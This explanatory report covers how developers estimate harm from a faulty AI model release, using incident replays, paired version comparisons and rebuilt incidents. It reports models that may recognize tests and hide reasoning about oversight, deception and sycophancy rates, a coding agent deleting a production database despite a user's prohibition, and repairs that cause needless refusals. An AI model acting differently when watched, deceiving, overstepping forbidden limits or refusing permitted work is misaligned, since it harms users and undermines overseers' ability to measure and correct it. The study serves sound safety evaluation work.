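An incident replay uses prompts logged while the faulty version was in use, so a fair sample of them should remove prefix shift but not environment error. This is an inference from OpenAI's results on new models.

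Removing prefix shift may not make the estimate more accurate, because the shift may have been offsetting part of the environment error. In the example above, the estimate would go from 25% below the true rate to 50% below it. The environment may also be harder to reproduce after an incident than it was for OpenAI, which replayed GPT-5.4 within weeks of its release. An incident team may have to rebuild a setup that engineers have already dismantled.

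The replay estimate for the medication incident is 4,800 harmful answers. If environment error were a factor of 1.2 in either direction, the true figure would be between 4,000 and 5,760. If the replay undercounted by a factor of 8, it would be 38,400. The range from 4,000 to 5,760 is more plausible because the fault, advice to stop a medicine, was in the text of the answers, unless the faulty version was using a tool when it gave that advice.

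Developers should not correct a replayed rate with a factor measured for another behavior or model version. The same pipeline produced forecasts 21 times too low for calculator hacking and 1.4 times too high for concealed uncertainty. If the older models' simulated rates are same-model replays, the live harassment rate was 1.2 times the replayed rate for GPT-5, 2.1 times for GPT-5.1 and 1.5 times for GPT-5.2.

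### Whether the model notices the replay

Models sometimes detect that they are being tested and behave differently. If the faulty version detected the replay and misbehaved less often as a result, the replayed rate would be lower than the field rate.

Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.2 on its own conversations, then showed a separate copy of the model the finished replayed and real conversations and asked whether each came from real use or a test. The copy classed 5.12 percent of replayed conversations and 5.38 percent of real ones as tests. It classed 98.9 to 100 percent of conventional evaluations as tests, largely because of obvious cues such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named solution.py. The real conversations it classed as tests mostly came from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

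That experiment shows whether a model can recognize a replay when asked. The researchers also searched GPT-5.2's reasoning for signs that it had raised the question unprompted. The model stated that it was in an alignment test in 0.007 percent of replayed conversations and 0.018 percent of real ones. They also measured metagaming, which a 2026 post on OpenAI's alignment blog defines as reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario the model has been given. For example, a model might consider whether hidden tests will check its code. The rates were 0.076 percent for replayed conversations and 0.12 percent for real ones.

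With 224,000 to 300,000 conversations in each group, all three differences are about four standard errors or more, so they are probably not due to chance. In each case the replayed model showed slightly less awareness than the live one. This suggests that the replay setup somehow differed from the live service, but it doesn't suggest that the model noticed the replay.

One reason for caution is that a model can take oversight into account without writing it down. The metagaming post describes an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model had a reason to falsify a log. Between a late stage of the model's training and its release, the share of runs with metagaming fell from 54.9 to 2.7 percent. The researchers can't yet tell whether the model had stopped reasoning this way or had only stopped writing the reasoning down.

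Even if the model rarely recognizes that it is being tested, recognition could distort the replayed rate if it occurs on the prompts that trigger the fault. If the faulty version recognized 5 percent of replays at random and never misbehaved on those, the replayed rate in the medication incident would fall only from 12 to 11.4 per 100,000. But the fault is rarer than GPT-5.2's unprompted remarks about testing in real conversations, which come to 18 per 100,000. If recognition were concentrated on the few susceptible prompts, it could hide most of the failures. The developer can check for this by replaying the reported failures and reading the model's reasoning for remarks about tests or monitoring.

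These results come from chat. Replays of coding agents contain more that could look artificial, including inactive credentials, simulated tool results and files older than the date in the prompt. Developers should therefore repeat the recognition test on agent replays instead of relying on the chat figures.

### Other behaviors measured both offline and live

OpenAI has published offline and live figures for sycophancy, the behavior that led to the GPT-4o rollback. The offline test in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) used a fixed set of messages that resembled real traffic and could draw a bad response. GPT-4o scored 0.145, and its successor gpt-5-main, the fast GPT-5 model, scored 0.052, which is 64 percent lower. In early trials with real users, the share of sycophantic answers fell by 69 percent for free users and 75 percent for paid users.

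The offline score and the live share are in different units, so only their relative changes can be compared. The new model's offline score was 36 percent of GPT-4o's, while its live share was 31 percent of GPT-4o's for free users and 25 percent for paid users. A developer that multiplied GPT-4o's live rate by the offline ratio would have overestimated the new model's rate by a factor of about 1.2 for free users and 1.4 for paid users. OpenAI calls the live figures preliminary. The mix of users in a replay also matters, because one model change can affect two groups differently, as it did here.

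The system card's deception figures differ more. OpenAI gave its models tasks designed to elicit deception, such as coding problems with no solution, a broken browsing tool and questions about a missing image. It also ran a monitor over conversations chosen to represent real traffic. These are the shares of answers it judged deceptive.

| Setting | o3 | gpt-5-thinking | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
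| Unsolvable coding tasks | 47% | 17% | 2.8 times |
| Broken browsing tool | 61% | 11% | 5.5 times |
| Missing image | 87% | 9% | 9.7 times |
| Representative conversations | 4.8% | 2.1% | 2.3 times |

The designed tests overstated how often the models deceived users and how much the newer model had improved. OpenAI had trained gpt-5-thinking on similar impossible tasks and broken tools, which may explain some of the difference. On an internal data set, the monitor caught 84 percent of deceptive answers, and 81 percent of its flags were correct. If those figures held for the representative conversations, correcting for the monitor's errors would barely change the 2.1 percent rate. But deception may be rarer in those conversations than in the internal data set, so a larger share of the flags could be false alarms.

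*Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Brazilian digital bank Nubank, tested full simulation, in which a model plays the customer. It compared simulated and live failure scores for four versions of an agent that handles card deliveries, using 250 simulated and 1,000 live conversations for each. The simulation ranked the best and worst versions correctly but swapped the middle two. The correlation was 0.74, which is weak evidence because, with only four points, unrelated scores would correlate at least that strongly, positively or negatively, about a quarter of the time. The worst version had a failure score of 0.556 in simulation and 0.437 live. Some of the researchers work for Guardrails AI, which makes the simulator.

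The simulated customers also wrote far more than real ones. Only 22.4 percent of simulated conversations contained 50 or fewer words from the customer, compared with 89.0 percent of live ones, and 25.2 percent had at least eight customer turns, compared with 10.6 percent of live ones. An incident replay avoids this problem by using real messages, but a developer should still compare ordinary features of the replayed and live conversations, such as length and number of turns, as well as their failure rates.

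An offline test could easily omit context such as user memory. In a passage that Willison quotes about the GPT-4o incident, OpenAI says that memory sometimes made the model's sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that memory broadly increased it.

### Finding the cause of a gap

A developer can measure its own environment error if some of the original answers survive. Suppose that in the medication incident, only the answers from the first week of the exposure window remain in the log. The developer replays a sample of 200,000 turns from that week and compares the new answers with the originals. The grader flags 24 replayed answers (12 per 100,000 turns) and 70 originals (35 per 100,000).

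The difference of 46 flags is nearly five standard errors, so it is not due to chance. Prefix shift can't explain it either, because both sets of answers come from the same prompts. If the rate of 35 held throughout the exposure window, the total would be 14,000 harmful answers instead of 4,800.

The developer should run the originals and the replays through the same frozen grader, in random order and with nothing to show which is which. If the log kept no reasoning for the originals, the grader shouldn't see the replays' reasoning either. The developer should also check whether the log saved answers before or after the output filter, and treat the replays the same way. In this example, clinicians then read all 94 flagged answers and confirm 41 of the 70 originals and 14 of the 24 replays. Those shares are nearly equal, so the grader isn't causing the gap.

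To split the gap, the developer next divides the turns by whether web search was available and by whether the conversation was short or long. It should group turns by what was true before the model answered, not by whether the original answer used search. If searching makes harm more likely, turns in which the model happened to search would contain more than their share of the original failures. On replay, the model would search in only some of those turns, so the replayed rate would look too low even in a perfect setup. Selecting turns because they were reported as failures causes the same problem.

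The first two columns of flags in the table show where the gap lies.

| Group | Turns | Original answers | First replay | Search restored | Search and summaries restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search, short | 120,000 | 12 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| No search, long | 40,000 | 18 | 6 | 6 | 16 |
| Search, short | 30,000 | 24 | 4 | 21 | 21 |
| Search, long | 10,000 | 16 | 3 | 10 | 15 |
| All turns | 200,000 | 70 | 24 | 48 | 63 |
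| Rate per 100,000 | | 35 | 12 | 24 | 31.5 |

Short conversations without search replay almost perfectly. Turns with search account for 33 of the 46 missing flags, and long conversations without search account for 12.

Harmful answers are rare, so a developer needs a lot of data to find a fault in the replay setup by counting them. It needs much less if it compares common features of the original and replayed answers, such as their length and how often they call a tool or mention a doctor. Suppose the original model searched the web in 30 percent of the turns where it could, and the replayed model in 7.5 percent. In a sample of 400 such turns, the original model would have searched in about 120 and the replayed model in about 30, which is enough of a difference to show that something is wrong with the search tool.

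The developer checks how the live service described the search tool and finds that the replay used an outdated description. When the replayed model did search, it also received current web pages instead of those from the time of the incident. The developer restores the live service's description and the stored pages, then reruns the turns with search. The total rises to 48 flags.

The remaining gap is mostly in long conversations. Service records show that once a conversation passed a certain length, the live system replaced its early messages with a summary, which sometimes left out the illness the medicine was for. The replay had used the full messages, so the model had more reason to be careful than in the live service. Restoring the original summaries raises the total to 63 flags, or 31.5 per 100,000.

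Sixty-three flags and 70 flags differ by less than one standard error, so the developer has no statistical reason to keep looking. Some error could still remain, because the ratio of the original rate to the replayed rate is 1.11, with a 95 percent interval of about 0.8 to 1.6. If the developer needs a tighter check, it has to grade and replay more turns.

A developer that keeps changing the replay setup until the two rates agree can fit noise or add a mistake that happens to offset another. The developer should therefore base each change on a record of what the live service did, and keep the change even if it moves the rates further apart. The rates should agree within each group as well as in total. Finally, the developer should repeat the comparison on new turns from the same week, with the setup unchanged.

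The developer can then use the repaired setup to replay prompts from the weeks whose answers are gone. The agreement found in the first week carries over only if the service ran the same way later, so the developer has to check whether tools, flags or system prompts changed during the rest of the window.

When no original answers survive, the developer can still test its replay setup on the current version by replaying last week's conversations and comparing the results with the answers users received, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.4. The current version may never show the fault, so the developer has to compare common features and other kinds of misbehavior. This can reveal a broken search tool or a wrong sampling setting, but not a mistake in the faulty version's settings, such as a missing line in its system prompt.

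## How much of the harm the faulty version added

The developer can't tell from an estimate of 4,800 harmful answers how many the update caused, because the previous version would also have given some harmful advice to the same users. The live rates that Williams and colleagues list for four GPT-5-series models are all above zero. Hateful content appeared in 11.4 of every 100,000 turns with GPT-5, 38.0 with GPT-5.1, 17.8 with GPT-5.2 and 39.0 with GPT-5.4. If OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-5.1 over its hateful answers and reported only the 38.0 per 100,000, readers would have blamed the update for all of it, even though GPT-5 already produced hateful content at nearly a third of that rate.

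The *excess harm* is the number of harmful answers expected from the faulty version minus the number expected from the previous version on the same prompts. If pᵢ is the faulty version's failure probability on prompt i and qᵢ is the previous version's, the excess is Σ(pᵢ − qᵢ). A developer needs the excess to know how much harm the release added, but a regulator who wants to know how much harmful advice reached the public needs the total, Σpᵢ.

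### Replaying the same prefixes through each version

To estimate how much harm the faulty version added, the developer runs the same sampled prefixes through both the faulty version and the previous one. One frozen grader then labels all the answers, with no indication of which version wrote them. After a rollback, the previous version is usually easy to run because it is serving users again.

To reproduce what these users would have received without the update, the previous version should run with the system prompt, settings and filters it had before the release, but with the date, user memory and retrieved documents from the logged turn.

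In the medication incident, the grader flagged 24 answers from the faulty version and 9 from the previous one. Both versions gave a flagged answer to three of the prefixes.

| | Previous version flagged | Previous version not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty version flagged | 3 | 21 | 24 |
| Faulty version not flagged | 6 | 199,970 | 199,976 |
| Total | 9 | 199,991 | 200,000 |

In the sample, the faulty version had 15 more flags than the previous version. Each prefix represents 200 served turns, so the update added about 3,000 of the 4,800 expected harmful answers, and the previous version would have given the other 1,800.

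The three prefixes flagged for both versions cancel in the subtraction, so the uncertainty comes from the 27 flagged for only one. Because flags are rare, the standard error of the difference is about √27, or 5.2 flags. The 95 percent interval is therefore 15 ± 10.2 flags, or roughly 1,000 to 5,000 harmful answers. The upper end can exceed the total of 4,800 because that total is also an estimate.

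An exact *McNemar test* checks whether the versions' failure rates differ. If they were the same, then on each of the 27 prefixes where only one version failed, it would be equally likely to be either one. A split at least as uneven as 21 to 6 would then have a probability of about 0.006. Smaller comparisons often can't show whether two versions differ. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it* (2026), Claude Opus 5 solved 28 of 30 solvable problems and Opus 4.8 solved 24. The problems that only one of them solved split 6 to 2, which gives a p-value of 0.29.

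To cut the standard error to 10 percent of the excess, the developer would have to run about 2.4 million prefixes through each version, compared with about 833,000 through the faulty version to estimate its rate with the same relative precision. The main benefit of pairing is that both versions answer the same questions. It lowers the standard error only slightly, to 5.2 flags from the 5.7 that two separate samples of 200,000 would have given.

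The update did not cause all 21 of the failures that occurred only with the faulty version. If failures were concentrated in one prompt in 2,000, as in the earlier example, about 18 prefixes would fail in one run of the faulty version but not in a second run of the same version. The comparison therefore supports a net increase of 15 failures, but it doesn't show which 15 users the update harmed.

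The update probably worsened an existing weakness, because three prefixes failed with both versions. If the two versions failed on unrelated prompts, the chance of even one shared prefix would be about one in a thousand. If the same 100 susceptible prompts failed 24 percent of the time with the faulty version and 9 percent with the previous one, about two would fail with both. Someone should read the three prompts before accepting this explanation, though, because a grader may wrongly flag both answers for the same reason.

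If the grader's false alarms are equally common with both versions, they cancel in the subtraction. An environment error that halves both rates also halves the excess, but leaves the ratio of 24 to 9 unchanged.

### When the log contains the faulty version's own answers

When the previous version continues a conversation that already contains the faulty version's replies, the previous version's replayed harm rate includes harm that results from the faulty version's mistakes.

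In the earlier example, the faulty version gave a harmful first answer in 1 percent of conversations and repeated the advice half the time when the user followed up. Suppose the previous version gives a harmful first answer in only 0.2 percent and repeats such advice equally often. In 100,000 conversations, the faulty version gives 1,000 harmful first answers and 500 harmful second ones. The previous version would have given 200 and 100 in its own conversations, so the true excess is 1,500 − 300 = 1,200. But when the previous version is run on the faulty version's log, 1,000 conversations already contain a harmful first answer instead of 200, so it gives 500 harmful second answers in addition to its 200 harmful first ones. The measured excess is 1,500 − 700 = 800, which is a third too low.

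Models do pick up habits from a history that another model wrote. Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *New Model, Old Habits*, gave agents linked tasks, such as a series of purchases within one budget, and changed the model partway through. After inheriting the history of the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B, Qwen3.5-27B mentioned the budget and checked its work less often, at close to the smaller model's rates. The researchers measure such a change as

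π = (v_XY − v_Y) / (v_X − v_Y),

where v_X and v_Y are how often models X and Y show a habit on their own histories, and v_XY is how often Y shows it on X's history. A value of 0 means that Y kept its own habits, and 1 means that it matched X.

The same formula can describe harm rates, although Choi and colleagues didn't measure those. If X is the faulty version and Y the previous one, a paired replay measures v_X − v_XY, which equals (1 − π) times the true excess. If π is 0.2, a measured excess of 3,000 would mean a true excess of 3,750.

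Misbehavior may persist within a conversation. *Old Habits Die Hard* (Simhi, Barez and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models on series of related questions. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models were sycophantic 25 percent of the time after a sycophantic turn and 11 percent of the time after an ordinary one. Some of this difference may come from the questions rather than the conversation history, because the researchers placed similar questions next to each other, and a model that fails on one may fail on the next for the same reason. The persistence weakened when they mixed questions from unrelated topics, which fits either explanation.

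The bias can go in either direction. In *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026) had one model write every turn but the last and a second model write the last, then compared the result with the second model's performance on its own history. Of the 72 possible switches among nine models, 22 percent made a statistically significant difference on a question-answering test and 25 percent did on an instruction-following test. Chance alone would produce about 5 percent. GPT-5-nano followed instructions 13 percentage points more often after Claude Sonnet 4.5's turns than after its own, while Claude Haiku 4.5 followed them about 8 points less often after GPT-5-nano's turns.

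Switching among three GPT-5 models changed scores little on the question-answering test, which suggests the bias may be small between neighboring versions from one developer. But on the instruction-following test, GPT-5-nano did about 10 points better when GPT-5-mini or GPT-5.2 had written the history. Both tests measure quality rather than harm, and the three models differ more in size than successive versions usually do, so we don't know how large the bias would be in an incident. The bias could even inflate the excess if bad advice in the history made the previous version more careful than usual.

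The developer can avoid most of the problem by looking separately at the first turn that the faulty version answered in each conversation. Any earlier answers came from the previous version, so the history is the same as it would have been without the update, unless the faulty version had influenced the user memory in another conversation. For later turns, the developer should report the excess separately as probably too low. This requires a log of which version wrote each answer, which Khraishi and colleagues also recommend for monitoring.

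Choi and colleagues found that replacing the history with a summary reduced the transfer of habits. That would not help here, because the faulty version would no longer receive the input it received in the field.

### Comparing live traffic before and after the release

If the developer has stored answers from before the release, it could compare the field rate in that period with the rate in the exposure window. Each version would then be continuing its own conversations, but users may have started asking different questions in the meantime.

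This is a serious concern because Williams and colleagues found that, for the median category, weekly variation within a deployment was larger than the variation between adjacent deployments. Above the 75th percentile of categories, the change of model made the larger difference.

Some of the variation within a deployment may come from OpenAI's changes to system prompts rather than from users, and some is probably due to chance. The GPT-5 sample has about 200,000 conversations from 14 weeks, or roughly 14,000 a week. If the weekly rates came from that sample, a behavior with a rate of 12 per 100,000 would produce fewer than two flags a week, and its weekly rate would often double or fall to zero by chance. The comparison also leaves out GPT-5.4, because its data cover too little of its deployment.

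A before-and-after comparison can therefore reveal a very large increase, but its estimate of a moderate one is unreliable. In the medication incident, the faulty version's rate is 12 per 100,000 and the previous version's is 4.5 on the same prompts. Suppose news of a drug recall doubled the share of users asking whether to stop a medicine during the exposure window. If all of the previous version's failures came from such questions, its rate in the weeks before would have been 2.25. A developer comparing the two periods would put the excess at 9.75 per 100,000, or 3,900 harmful answers, instead of 7.5 per 100,000, or 3,000.

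Software teams avoid this by comparing two versions at the same time. Google's *Canarying Releases* defines canarying as deploying a change to part of a service for a limited time and evaluating it. The part that receives the change is the canary, and the rest is the control. *canary analysis* (2018), an article on Google's automated service for such tests, describes the service as a way to find out whether the canary is meaningfully worse than the control, not whether it is healthy in absolute terms.

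In many incidents, the service ran both versions for a time, as it did during the release and rollback in the GPT-4o episode. If the developer assigned users at random and each version served a million turns in the same hours, grading all the stored answers would give about 120 flags for the faulty version and 45 for the previous one. This would include any follow-on harm, as long as the developer excluded users who switched versions mid-conversation. The comparison would be misleading if the update had reached some countries or paying customers first, because their questions may differ.

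### Rebuilding a reported incident without logs

An outside investigator who has neither the prompts nor the withdrawn version can test whether the reported cause produces the harm. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) presents ROGUE-AI, a system in which AI agents collect public reports of incidents involving other agents and rebuild the incidents offline. From 253 reports, it produced 108 replications of 96 incidents. Each replication has an incident condition, which contains the hazard blamed in the report, and 106 also have at least one *matched control*, a copy meant to differ only in lacking that hazard. After each session, code checks the files, records and messages for evidence of harm.

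One replication covers a coding agent from the software company Replit. In July 2025, the agent deleted a customer's production database although the user had forbidden changes. The report attributes the deletion to a development setup that shared its database with the live site. In the rebuilt incident, running the project's ordinary tests wipes 1,206 live records, while in the control the tests use a temporary database. Current models wiped the records in about half of the incident sessions and in none of the 15 control sessions.

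For each model, Wang and colleagues estimate

Pr[h | do(H)] − Pr[h | do(¬H)],

where h is the harm, H is the hazard, and "do" means that the experimenter inserted or removed the hazard. Across all the replications, five current models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek caused harm in 18 to 33 percent of incident sessions and at most 1 percent of control sessions. This is good evidence that the blamed hazards matter.

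These percentages are not field rates, because every incident session contains the hazard and most ordinary sessions don't. If one coding session in 10,000 had tests connected to a live database, and the agent wiped the database in a quarter of those sessions, the field rate would be 2.5 per 100,000 sessions. Public reports rarely give any basis for estimating how common the hazard is, but a developer could search its own logs for sessions that contained it.

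The percentages also describe current models, because few reports name the model involved. They depend heavily on which incidents Wang and colleagues rebuilt, because differences between replications explain 75 percent of the variance in harm rates, while differences between models explain only 2 percent.

The researchers report reproducing the harm in 89 percent of the 108 replications, but the five models did so in only 57 (53 percent) during the main runs. AI agents read the transcripts of the other 51 to find out why no harm had occurred. The system then tried older or weaker models, allowed more turns or restored missing product details, making the same changes to the controls. This reproduced the harm in 39 more replications. The 89 percent is therefore the share of replications in which at least one tested model could make the mistake, sometimes after adjustments, and does not measure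 how often the mistake occurs.

A single rebuilt incident is also weak evidence about the original. Another model rebuilt 11 incidents without seeing the existing replications. The two sets had similar overall rates of harm (11 of 30 sessions compared with 11 of 33), but they agreed in only 6 of the 11 cases on whether the incident repeated.

### Testing the repair

The developer in the medication incident can run the repaired version on the same 200,000 prefixes. Suppose the grader flags 4 answers, one on a prefix that also failed with the faulty version and one on a prefix that also failed with the previous version. Then 23 prefixes failed only with the faulty version and 3 failed only with the repaired version, which gives a p-value of about 0.0001. In the comparison with the previous version, 8 prefixes failed only with the previous version and 3 only with the repaired version, which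 gives a p-value of 0.23. The developer can say that the repair reduced the harm on these prompts, but not that the repaired version is safer than the one before the update.

This test is fair only if the developer didn't use the same prompts to make the repair. A model trained on those 24 failures, or a system prompt edited until they disappeared, may do well on those prompts without doing better on similar ones. The developer should set aside part of the sample before work on the repair begins, or draw a new one afterward. New data can change a conclusion even without such tuning. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it* repeated two comparisons between model versions with fresh runs, and only one of the differences persisted.

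Tests based on past failures can still guide repairs. After incidents with a long-running internal model, OpenAI paused the model's use and built adversarial evaluations from the observed failures. It reports that improving performance on these evaluations led to safer behavior in production. That supports using such tests to choose between repairs, but not to estimate how often a failure occurs in real use.

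Replaying later turns from the faulty version's conversations mainly shows how the repaired version would treat users who return to those conversations. The first turn the faulty version answered in each conversation is a better guide to new conversations.

A repair can also cause a different fault. For example, the repaired version might refuse to discuss medicines at all. A grader that looks only for harmful advice would count every refusal as a success, so the developer should also grade the same answers for needless refusals. Even then, replaying single turns could understate how often the repaired version refuses needlessly. In the tests by Simhi and colleagues that invited refusals, models refused about 90 percent of the time after a refusal and about a third of the time otherwise. The faulty version's log probably contains few refusals about medicines, so the replay would rarely show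 what happens after the repaired version has refused.

Safety filters can make it hard to judge whether a repair worked. Wang and colleagues ran their replications on a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, but in 30 of them Anthropic's safety filter returned empty replies in the incident condition. The researchers excluded those, along with 15 that had a setup error. In the remaining 63, the model caused harm in 12 percent of incident sessions, compared with 15 to 35 percent for the five earlier models. That result doesn't show how the model would have behaved in the 30 replications the filter blocked. A developer replaying logged prompts should count blocked answers separately, because a later change to the filter could expose a fault that the repair didn't fix.
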